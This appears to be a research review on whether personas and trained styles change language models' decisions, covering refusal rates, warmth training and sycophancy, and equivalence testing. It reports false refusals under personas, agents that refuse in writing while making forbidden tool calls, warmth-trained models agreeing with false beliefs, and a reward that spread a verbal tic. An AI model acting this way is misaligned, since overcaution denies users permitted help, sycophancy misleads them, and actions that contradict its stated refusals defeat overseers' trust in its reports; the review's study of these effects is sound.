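An equivalence test requires evidence for a claim of neutrality. The researcher first states a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the actual difference. If the whole interval is inside the margin, the data support equivalence at the usual 5 percent level. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5 percent each, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out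 a gain larger than the margin.

For accuracy on the same $n$ questions in two formats, let $s$ be the share of results that changed between right and wrong, and $\delta$ the net difference in accuracy. The interval extends on either side of $\delta$ by approximately

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{s-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose 10 percent of the results changed and the gains and losses balanced exactly, so that $s = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0$. With 100 questions, the interval is plus or minus 5.2 points, so even two identical scores can't rule out a loss of 5 points. The interval is plus or minus 3.7 points with the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and 2.3 points with 500 questions. Narrowing it to plus or minus 1 point takes about 2,700 questions.

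These are also the most favourable cases, because they assume an observed difference of exactly zero. Two equally accurate formats will usually differ a little by chance, which moves one end of the interval further from zero. A researcher would need about 8,600 questions for an 80 percent chance of showing that two equally accurate formats differ by less than 1 point. The number also depends on how many results change between formats. If a quarter of them change, as in the data from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 6,800 questions just to narrow the interval to 1 point either side of the observed difference. If only 2 percent change, 540 are enough. Running the same questions repeatedly also narrows the interval, but then the conclusion applies only to those questions.

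The analysis so far concerns average accuracy. In the worked example, 10 percent of the results changed even though the test was on track to pass. To show that individual decisions stay the same, a researcher would have to set a margin for the excess disagreement defined earlier and run the model repeatedly in both formats. This method also works for questions with no wrong answer, because it compares only the model's choices.

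The margin has to suit the decision. A 3-point margin may be reasonable for loan approvals but would be useless for wrongful refusals, because the fivefold rise in the earlier example is a change of only 0.4 points, well within the margin.

Chun and Elkins give an example of a convincing result, although they varied the text of the request, not the format of the answer. They gave eight models nine cases with explicit rules, on loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. Each case came with either an emotional plea or a neutral passage of about the same length. The approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with the plea, and the 95 percent interval, from −1.7 to +1.4, was within their margin of 3 points either way. Of 6,734 matched pairs of decisions, 2.9 percent differed, split fairly evenly between the two directions.

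Chun and Elkins also checked whether the models changed their decisions when the right decision changed. Without this check, a model that denied every application would pass the equivalence test perfectly. In one case, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672. Raising the score to 700 changed the right decision from denial to approval. Across all such changes, the models reached the right decision 82 percent of the time.

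The rules probably made neutrality easier. A credit score is either above the threshold or below it, whereas the narrators on Reddit had no rule to settle their quarrels. Pooling eight models also hides differences between them. Mistral 7B's approval rate was 2.6 points lower after an emotional plea, and the interval, −4.5 to −0.5, extends beyond the margin. Unequal numbers of missing replies could explain that result, but a developer who uses Mistral 7B could not rely on the average for all eight.

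## Do personas change what models refuse?

A model can mistakenly decline a harmless request, which is called a false refusal, or mistakenly carry out a harmful one. If a persona affected only presentation, both mistakes would stay as common as before, even though a pirate persona and a librarian persona would word their refusals differently.

Whether a persona should leave a model's refusals unchanged depends on the kind of persona. "Be brief and cheerful" sets a manner, "You are HAL 9000" assigns the identity of a fictional computer known for disobeying orders, and "You are a safety monitor" assigns a duty. Only the first can fairly count as a change in presentation. A model whose job is to spot dangers ought to refuse more often, and if it does, it is following the new instruction.

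A persona's identity can be a reason for a model to refuse a request. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that the model HER-32B sometimes declined to write an introduction for a persona with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups. A request for a cheerful tone would be unlikely to raise that concern.

Most experiments on refusals assign the model an identity or a duty, so they are weaker evidence about tone than they might seem. They are still relevant because, as Marks and colleagues argue, a manner may imply a whole character.

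### Copying a way of speaking

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing manner alone. The researchers told four Chinese models (Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek V3 and Hunyuan Standard) to copy a given person's writing style and choice of words, then asked for a remark about one of 240 social groups. The personas ranged from "a good person" to athletes, politicians and dictators. The requests ranged from neutral ones to open demands for something toxic.

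Most personas lowered refusal rates in Qwen and Ernie below the default. In DeepSeek, several personas, including athletes, raised them, while some dictators lowered them or had no effect. Hunyuan's refusal rates changed less, and unevenly. Even "a good person" lowered refusal rates in Qwen, Ernie and Hunyuan and raised them in DeepSeek. The character's habits can't fully explain these changes, because the same character had opposite effects on different models.

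Gender mattered too. Wherever refusals differed significantly between male and female personas, the models refused more often when copying a woman.

The size of these effects is uncertain because Liu and colleagues collected three replies to each prompt and recorded a refusal only if all three were refusals. If a model refuses with probability $p$ each time, independently, the recorded rate is $p^3$. A fall from 90 to 80 percent would then be recorded as a fall from 73 to 51 percent, and a fall from 20 to 10 percent as one from 0.8 to 0.1 percent. The recorded change has the same direction as the real one but can be much larger or smaller.

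The same rule probably explains why refusal rates fell when identical prompts were sent ten times. In Qwen, the rate fell from about 30 percent to below 20. Each request was separate and the model had no memory of the earlier ones, so the drop can't be a reaction to the repetition. If a prompt counts as refused only when the model has refused it every time so far, more attempts can lower the rate but never raise it. On that reading, at least a third of the prompts Qwen first refused would have received an answer within ten tries, with no change of persona.

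This may also not have been a test of manner alone, since a model that copies the vocabulary of "a hateful person" will say hateful things.

### Fifteen identities and sixteen open models

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested for false refusals in models assigned one of 15 personas. The personas were defined by gender, race, religion or disability, such as "a Black person" or "a transgender man". Sixteen open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate how polite a text is, or judge whether it is offensive. None of these tasks involves producing anything harmful, so every refusal counted as false.

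Each task came in nine paraphrases, combining three wordings with three levels of strictness. The model could answer freely, had to reply with only a label, or had to reply with only a label and was told it must pick one.

The models refused 1.4 percent of the requests about logic, 5.6 percent of those about politeness and 14.7 percent of those about offensiveness. Two Llama 2 models account for 70 percent of the offensiveness average. The table compares some of the models on the offensiveness task with and without a persona.

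| Model | Refused without a persona (%) | Refused with a persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | about 0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0 | 3.8 |

In the Llama and Qwen families, false refusals nearly disappeared in the newer models. In Gemma, they rose from almost none in the first generation to up to 13 percent in the second. Differences in the developers' safety training seem a likelier cause of this pattern than spare capacity, since within the Qwen1.5 generation the 32-billion-parameter model refused 17.3 percent of the requests and the 7-billion one only 0.4 percent.

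#### Are persona effects overestimated?

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that persona effects "have been overestimated, and might be due to other factors". They base this on a statistical analysis in which the choice of model best predicted refusal, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt.

But that analysis covers only prompts that contain a persona, so it can estimate the effect of making the persona Black or Christian, but not the effect of having a persona at all. It also pools models that never refuse with models that nearly always do, so the choice of model was bound to appear as the most important factor.

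The paper's comparison with persona-free prompts, shown in the table, is the better test, and its results for several models go against the paper's conclusion. Almost every refusal by Qwen1.5 32B and the two Gemma 2 models appeared only when the prompt named a persona. The conclusion fits the newest Llama and Qwen models, where personas had hardly any effect to overestimate.

The persona prompts ask how, say, "a Muslim person" would classify the text, rather than telling the model to be that person. The persona-free prompts just ask for a classification. Predicting what a whole group finds offensive is a different and more delicate question, and a model might refuse because it involves generalising about the group. Refusal rates did vary by group, from 4.2 percent for an able-bodied person to 14.7 percent for a Black person, averaged over models and tasks. Because the persona prompts change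 the content of the request, the comparison can't show that a change in presentation alone causes refusals.

#### Open and forced answers

In some models, refusals depended heavily on how strictly the prompt limited the form of the answer. When free to answer as they liked, Gemma 2 9B refused 40 percent of the offensiveness requests and Qwen1.5 32B refused 52 percent. Only a third of the prompts left the answer open, but they produced nearly all of both models' refusals. When told to reply with only the label, both models must have refused well under 1 percent of requests, so the format instruction removed almost all of the persona's effect.

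Figures from Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues imply that Llama 2 13B refused more often when the prompt demanded a label than when the answer was open, although their paper lists it among the models that tend to do the reverse. It refused 74 percent of the open prompts but 87 percent overall, so it must have refused about 94 percent of the prompts that demanded a label.

Some of the recorded refusals to open prompts may have been ordinary answers. The scoring program counted as a refusal any reply that began with "no" and a comma or full stop. Two of the three open wordings ask whether a certain person *would* classify the text in some way, and "No, a Muslim person would not..." is a natural answer to that. The third isn't a yes-or-no question, and the odds of a recorded refusal were about a fifth as high as with the first. Nobody checked the program's refusal labels by hand. Scoring errors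 could therefore explain part of the rise in refusals in the Qwen and Gemma models. They are a less likely explanation for Llama 2 13B, which refused most often when it had to give a label.

### Personas in long conversations

All of these experiments used conversations with only one question and one reply. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas*, looked at what happens later in a conversation. They had seven models, including Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. The conversations ran to more than 100 rounds, and in each one the user either interviewed the character about itself or asked for ordinary help with things like recipes and travel plans.

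At ten points in each conversation, the researchers inserted questions from XSTest. This set contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python script, and similar questions that are harmful. It therefore measures both how often a model refuses harmless questions and how often it answers harmful ones.

At the start, the personas led the models to answer more harmful questions and refuse more harmless ones than they did without a persona. The models became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. If the personas had only made them more likely to answer, they would have refused fewer harmless questions.

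One of the false refusals suggests how this can happen. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying Juno wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant". Without a persona, the model explained where Minnie lives in the cartoons. The refusal has more to do with Juno's attitude than with safety.

As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful questions, until they refused about as many as they did without a persona. They also gradually stopped sounding like their characters, especially when the user asked for ordinary help. The simplest explanation is that the persona's effect on refusals faded as the persona did. This pattern is fairly good evidence that the persona had caused the models to refuse less.

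False refusals, by contrast, became more common in the interviews, where the models stayed in character longer, but not in the conversations about ordinary tasks. A fading persona can't explain this increase, and the researchers don't explain it in detail.

Because of the drift, a developer who tests a persona with a single question sees it at full strength. That test is probably more relevant for most users, since the conversations studied were longer than 99.99 percent of those in a large collection of real chats. The larger models differed less from their normal behaviour, but the differences were still significant in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

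### Safety duties and expert roles

A persona can also make a model more cautious. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote a "safety monitor" persona and tested it on 79 jailbreak prompts, requests designed to get around a model's safety training. Refusals rose from 42 prompts (53.2 percent) to 56 (70.9 percent). The model appears to be Qwen2.5 7B, which refused 42 with no system prompt. It refused 44 with its default system prompt, so the persona produced 12 more refusals than the model's normal set-up.

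The full persona includes instructions to evaluate each interaction for risks and to keep firm boundaries against harmful content. These instructions are a policy on refusals, so the increase in refusals is to be expected and isn't evidence that tone changes a model's decisions.

The shortest version consists only of the sentence "You are a safety monitor." It doesn't mention refusing, yet refusals rose by 8.9 points, or seven more prompts. That is a small number, but the result fits the idea that a model given a job title also adopts the habits of that job.

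All three of the study's safety tests consist of harmful or potentially unsafe requests, so they can't show whether the safety monitor would also reject harmless ones. A developer would need to know that before using the monitor.

The effect also did not appear in every model. On the same 79 prompts, the safety persona raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 19.0 to 29.1 percent, but Mistral 7B refused 68.4 percent with or without the persona. Two small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 refused none of the prompts in either case. Hu and colleagues think this training had removed the tendency to refuse that a persona might have strengthened.

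Expert personas had a different drawback. They lowered accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, from 71.6 percent to 68.0 percent with a one-line persona and to 66.3 percent with a long one. Hu and colleagues read the answers directly from the probabilities of the four letters, so unreadable replies can't be the cause. The exam has about 14,000 questions, so even the smaller drop means about 500 fewer right answers. The researchers suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but they did not test this explanation.

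Refusal rates hardly changed when averaged over all 12 personas in the study. In Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the average was within one point of the rate without a persona. But the 12 include both a "compliant assistant" and the safety monitor, whose effects may well have cancelled each other out.

### A psychology experiment

The personas in Bose (2026), *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, do not mention safety or any profession. Bose ran classic psychology experiments on language models, including one on group loyalty. In the original, people learn that they belong to an arbitrary group, such as those who prefer Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's. They then divide points between members of the two groups, and tend to favour their own.

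When the prompt named the experiment and gave no persona, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B refused to take part 38 times out of 160, or 23.8 percent. Adding one sentence that described it as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony reduced this to 4 refusals. A sentence that instead described it as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable with disagreement reduced it to 3. These are drops of about 2.5 and 2.8 in log-odds, six or seven times the 0.4 used earlier to illustrate the effect of a tone.

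The two personas had the same effect, which is odd because they are nearly opposites. If refusals followed the character's habits, the skeptic should have declined more often than the cooperative persona. Perhaps any identity makes the task seem like role-play, and so less like real discrimination. Bose leaves this open, and notes that testing a persona with a name but no traits would help settle it.

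In three other versions of the experiment, which either didn't name the study or used invented groups, the model refused 10.0 to 19.4 percent of the time without a persona and at most 4.4 percent with one. The pattern therefore held across different prompts, although it comes from a single model.

A short personality description can also determine a model's decision. In another of Bose's experiments, a scripted partner asked the model for a favour that required a sacrifice. The model always agreed when given the cooperative persona and almost never agreed when given the skeptical one, whether or not the partner had done it a favour first. The model can follow a phrase like "comfortable disagreeing with others" as an instruction, even though it reads like a description of temperament.

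Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that whether two small open models refuse a request depends partly on how those models represent their own persona internally.

### Newer closed models

No published study seems to have compared refusals across personas in the strongest closed models of late 2026, or across ChatGPT's personality settings, so outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's statement that a personality leaves the safety rules unchanged. *PersonaHate* (2026) found that persona prompts made three older closed models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, refuse requests for hateful content less often.

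The closest test on more recent models varied the wording of the system prompt. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models 36 prompts about biological research under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied by no more than 6.7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro.

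The stability of the Claude models may come from something outside the models themselves. In the main part of the study, 99.8 percent of the refusals by Anthropic's models fell under the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals followed a few standard templates rather than reasoning about each case, and they attribute the refusals to Anthropic's service as a whole. If a separate filter blocks certain topics before the model replies, a persona can't change that decision unless the filter also takes the persona into account. Refusals would then stay the same for much the same reason that a finished text does when it is displayed differently. That stability wouldn't show that personas leave the model's own judgement unchanged, so a developer couldn't rely on it for requests that the filter lets through.

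### When an agent declines and acts anyway

A refusal is easy to recognise when a model can only write. It is harder to recognise with agents, models that can also call tools, for instance to look up records or change a password. An agent can decline a request in its message to the user and still carry it out through a tool.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often a model makes a forbidden tool call but refuses the request in its final message. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools from six fields, such as medicine, finance and law, and asked them to do things that the field's rules forbid. The GAP rate counts only cases where the final message also revealed no personal data.

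All six models sometimes refused a request in writing while also making a forbidden tool call. The rate was mostly below 10 percent, but for GPT-5.2 it reached 28 percent when the system prompt encouraged the use of tools. In that condition, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. When the system prompt instead told the models to check whether each action was authorised, the models still did this in 219 cases, about 5 percent of the interactions.

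Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which comes after the tool calls, so a refusal there doesn't necessarily contradict the model's earlier actions. A model might open a patient's file and then, because of what it contains, decline to pass it on. That refusal comes too late to prevent the privacy breach. The GAP rate also doesn't measure overall safety, since a model that never refuses in writing scores zero however many forbidden calls it makes.

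Giving a model a tool adds a new possible decision. Without tools, a model can agree to open a patient's file but can't open it. With a tool, the model often writes the call as JSON, much like the structured output in the accuracy tests, but software then executes it, and the result adds new information to the conversation. So a comparison between a chatbot and an agent is not a test of presentation, even if the underlying model is the same.

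A developer can still test whether a persona is neutral in an agent by keeping the tools fixed and changing only the manner. But the test has to record actions as well as words, because the written refusal rate combines two outcomes:

$$P(\text{text refuses}) = P(\text{text refuses, no forbidden call}) + P(\text{text refuses, forbidden call}).$$

Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful requests under a formal persona and the same 100 under a friendly one, and refuses 30 in writing each time. In 2 of those 30 cases under the formal persona, and 20 under the friendly one, it also makes a forbidden call. The written refusal rates are identical, but the agent truly refuses 28 requests under the formal persona and only 10 under the friendly one.

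## Does training a style change only the style?

A trained style affects every reply, unlike a prompted one. If Marks and colleagues' reasoning is right, training a style should also bring in more of a character's other habits than prompting does. The most thorough test so far looked at warmth, which many companies now train into their chatbots.

### Five warmer models

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound like a close and supportive friend, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts, and checked a sample of 50. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. The fine-tuned models' replies scored as warmer with both human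 raters and an automatic measure.

The rewriting instructions were to use informal language and the word "we", but also to reassure the user and validate their feelings. This goes a little beyond form, since reassurance adds content to a reply. The instructions did not include agreeing with the user on matters of fact.

The original and warm models answered four sets of questions in their own words: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA, MedQA (medical exam cases, reworded as questions about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation). GPT-4o graded the answers, with instructions to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one, so a friendly preamble shouldn't have lowered a model's score.

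The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that accounts for differences between models and tasks. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a University of Oxford press release on the study, gives an example. When the researchers asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945, the original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model called the question an "intriguing piece of history", replied that many people believe he did escape, and cited declassified US documents in support.

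The researchers also added remarks about the user to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

Those 11 points include more than sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), because the warm models also made more errors when users stated no false belief. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the gap was 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, averaged over all the added remarks. The false belief therefore accounts for about 3.4 points.

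#### The range of 10 to 30 points

The abstract and the press release both give the rise in errors as 10 to 30 points. That range is well above the averages, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain how they got it, but the detailed results in the 2025 version suggest how. The table shows how many points each model's error rate rose, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
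|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Including the other kinds of remark, there are 90 combinations of model and message. Errors rose by 10 points or more in only about a third of them, nearly all involving Mistral Small or Qwen, and the largest rise was 27.5 points. GPT-4o's errors mostly rose by 2 to 8 points. The range therefore seems to describe the worst-affected combinations.

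After the training, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on plain questions hardly changed, but its error rate rose by 13 percentage points when the user was sad. A developer who tested only plain questions might have concluded that the training was harmless.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks, starting with general ability. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, changed by less than 3 points in every model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points and GPT-4o about 2, while the other three held steady or gained slightly. Most of the models had therefore not become less capable in general. Most scores may have held up because a multiple-choice exam leaves little room for warmth, but GSM8K requires written solutions, and the researchers leave open which features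 of a task make the problem appear.

The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. On AdvBench, a set of such requests, refusal rates changed by no more than 2 points. AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so it can't show whether warm models refuse those more or less often.

The 2025 version has some evidence on that. Ibrahim and colleagues searched all replies for phrases such as "I can't" and left the matches out of most of their accuracy figures. Among about 14,000 replies to medical questions, the search found 633 refusals by the original Llama 3.1 70B and 50 by the warm version. In the 8B model, the number fell from 708 to 56. On trivia questions, Mistral Small's refusals rose from 14 to 147. The search may miss refusals that are warmly worded, so the real drops could be smaller. But if the figures are roughly right, warmth training did not change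 refusals of dangerous requests, yet made two models refuse far fewer medical questions.

Length could also have explained the rise in errors, since the warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877) and longer replies contained slightly fewer errors. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 6.99 points.

#### Training a cold style

The most informative control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be concise, direct and emotionally neutral. According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced these cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any fact lost in the first rewriting would be missing from both. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the cold replies. The resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original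 models. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the conditions.

This makes it hard to blame the warm models' errors on fine-tuning itself or on the conversations. It also suggests that some trained styles have little effect, at least on average accuracy. In the 2025 results, Qwen's accuracy after cold training stayed within 1.3 points of the original in all 18 kinds of message, which would probably pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points.

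By contrast, cold training raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Training on the same cold replies thus had little effect on accuracy in one model but a larger effect in another, just as warmth training had little effect on arithmetic but a larger effect on medical facts. A developer who finds that a style change has little effect on one model or one kind of decision can't assume the same for others.

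The comparison between warm and cold doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of warmth. The cold instructions asked for a focus on information, which might improve accuracy by itself, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. For GPT-4o, they also had to train the cold version at a lower learning rate, so each step changed the weights less.

#### Asking for warmth instead

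Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt without changing the weights. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training. In the 2025 results, the prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy on plain questions by 4.1 points, compared with 9.7 for training. The prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas training had lowered it by 4.8. When users stated false beliefs, the prompt lowered accuracy by up to 11.8 points for Qwen and up to 3.7 for Llama.

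This fits the prediction that a requested style brings fewer other habits with it. The evidence would be stronger if the prompted and trained models were equally warm, since less warmth could also explain the smaller effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has these drawbacks. Commercial developers may train more carefully, and messages that combine a personal disclosure, strong emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. But the training conversations were general, and a companionship app might train on much more emotional material.

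### A reply with a different control

The study lacked a comparison with models fine-tuned on the unrewritten replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They took 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each, once on the unrewritten replies and once on warm versions. The table gives the change in score on three of the four question sets from the original study. In each cell, the first figure is for the unrewritten replies and the second is for the warm ones.

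| Model | TruthfulQA (points) | TriviaQA (points) | MedQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

Average scores fell 6.3 points after training on the unmodified replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss in this experiment. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which are long conversations, and the tests, which are single questions.

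It isn't clear how this fits with the cold control, where training on the same kind of conversation did little or no harm. Several differences could matter. Shi and colleagues used ten times as many conversations and only small models, while the smallest model with a cold version had 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o had rewritten the cold replies, while the original replies came from older versions of ChatGPT and may have been worse training examples. TriviaQA scoring also required an exact match here, which can penalise a correct answer in a chatty sentence.

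In their reply, Shi and colleagues also didn't test these models on the cases in which warmth did the most harm, which were factual questions from sad users with false beliefs. Their sycophancy test asks for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user has stated a view. All three models sided with the user more than 93 percent of the time before any training, which left so little room for an increase that the test could hardly have detected an effect of warmth. An experiment could settle the question by training the same models on untouched, warm and cold replies and testing them with the full range of messages.

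If Shi and colleagues are right, the errors come from fine-tuning on mismatched data and not from the warmth. That dispute matters less to someone who only wants to know whether training a style leaves decisions unchanged, because a developer who wants a warmer model has to fine-tune it on something, and the model's answers can end up wrong whichever part of the process is responsible.

#### Warmth in the right places

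Shi and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by doing the warm training on a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. No model then lost more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. The models' tone may also have changed less. On a test that scored replies to counselling questions from 1 to 5, Llama's empathy rose by 0.14 points, compared with 0.81 after training on the large warm set. Qwen's empathy fell after training on the smaller set. On other measures, empathy rose in nearly all cases with the smaller set.

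Shi and colleagues also trained versions whose tone suited the subject: direct for facts, firm for corrections, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm for personal troubles. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, these versions scored 3 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons. The test has only 125 questions, and training a model to be firm with mistaken users partly teaches it how to handle disagreement. Even so, the critics' own data is evidence that the tone of the training replies affects more than the model's tone. Shi and colleagues conclude that both the data and the tone contributed.

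Their results with prompts were as mixed as those in the original study. With the same warm system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 39 to 65 percent on GSM8K but fell from 55 to 43 percent on MedQA, while GPT-4o mini lost 7 points on GSM8K.

### Can a model be warm without agreeing?

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that training can partly separate warmth from agreement. Ordinary warmth training made the models comply more with unsafe requests. Training on data from personas low in agreeableness made them both warmer and safer than the original models, with a modest loss of accuracy on MMLU.

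The proposed explanation uses directions in a model's activations, like the style directions that Xu and Sheng edited. If $\theta$ is the angle between the direction for warmth and the direction for compliance, moving the activations a distance $\delta$ towards warmth also moves them

$$\delta \cos\theta$$

towards compliance. At a right angle, the second movement is zero. The low-agreeableness training brought the two directions closer to a right angle than ordinary warmth training did in three of four models. However, ordinary warmth training had also reduced the overlap compared with the original models, so the angle alone can't explain why it made them less safe. The drop in safety also conflicts with the steady AdvBench results of Ibrahim and colleagues.

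More recent models still show some link between warmth and agreement, at least with prompts. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy over several turns, tested a prompt that combined moderate warmth with rules about holding a position under pressure. The prompt lowered the sycophancy rate from 27.4 to 8.2 percent in GPT-6-Astra and by roughly half or more in three other models. The rules are instructions on what to decide, so that drop isn't evidence about tone.

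A more useful comparison is with a second prompt that had the same rules in a neutral register, where sycophancy was 5 to 18 points lower still. The warm prompt also told the models to acknowledge what users disclosed about themselves, so warmth may not account for the whole difference. But with the neutral prompt, the models more often failed to recognise what the user had disclosed.

### Goblins

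Training a style for one setting can also change how a model writes in others. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The pattern became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to Nerdy, one of the personalities that users could select at the time.

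Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that makes goblins about

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

times as common with Nerdy as without it. The system prompt for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains part of this. The rest came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model produces replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" in them, in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

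The training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. As mentions of goblins became more common in those samples, they also became more common in samples without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can strengthen such a habit. When a rewarded style contains a verbal tic, the model produces the tic more often. Some of its replies then become examples for later fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

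OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

This episode shows a style spreading, but OpenAI only counted words, so it doesn't show that any decisions changed. A goblin in a metaphor doesn't affect whether the advice around it is right. The episode also shows that ChatGPT's personality settings involve more than a prompt that users can switch on and off. OpenAI trains its models to follow them, and that training can affect people who never chose the personality. A tendency to agree could in principle spread in the same way, and it would be harder to notice than an unusual word.

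### A polite opening that led to refusals

A model can also learn a response template from training examples that all begin the same way. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied why safety training leads to false refusals, such as refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. They fine-tuned small base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. A typical safe reply begins with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then explains the danger. They made one version of the data with only the explanations and another with "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation.

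The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then answered the harmless questions in XSTest and in OKTest, a similar set.

| Safe replies in the training data | XSTest, harmless questions answered (%) | OKTest, harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 71 | 60 |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 44 | 46 |
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39 | 41 |

Training with a four-word polite opening caused most of the damage that an outright refusal caused, with no clear gain in safety. On two sets of harmful requests, the model complied with 2 and 6 percent after training on the explanations alone, and with 2 and 4 percent after training on explanations with the polite opening.

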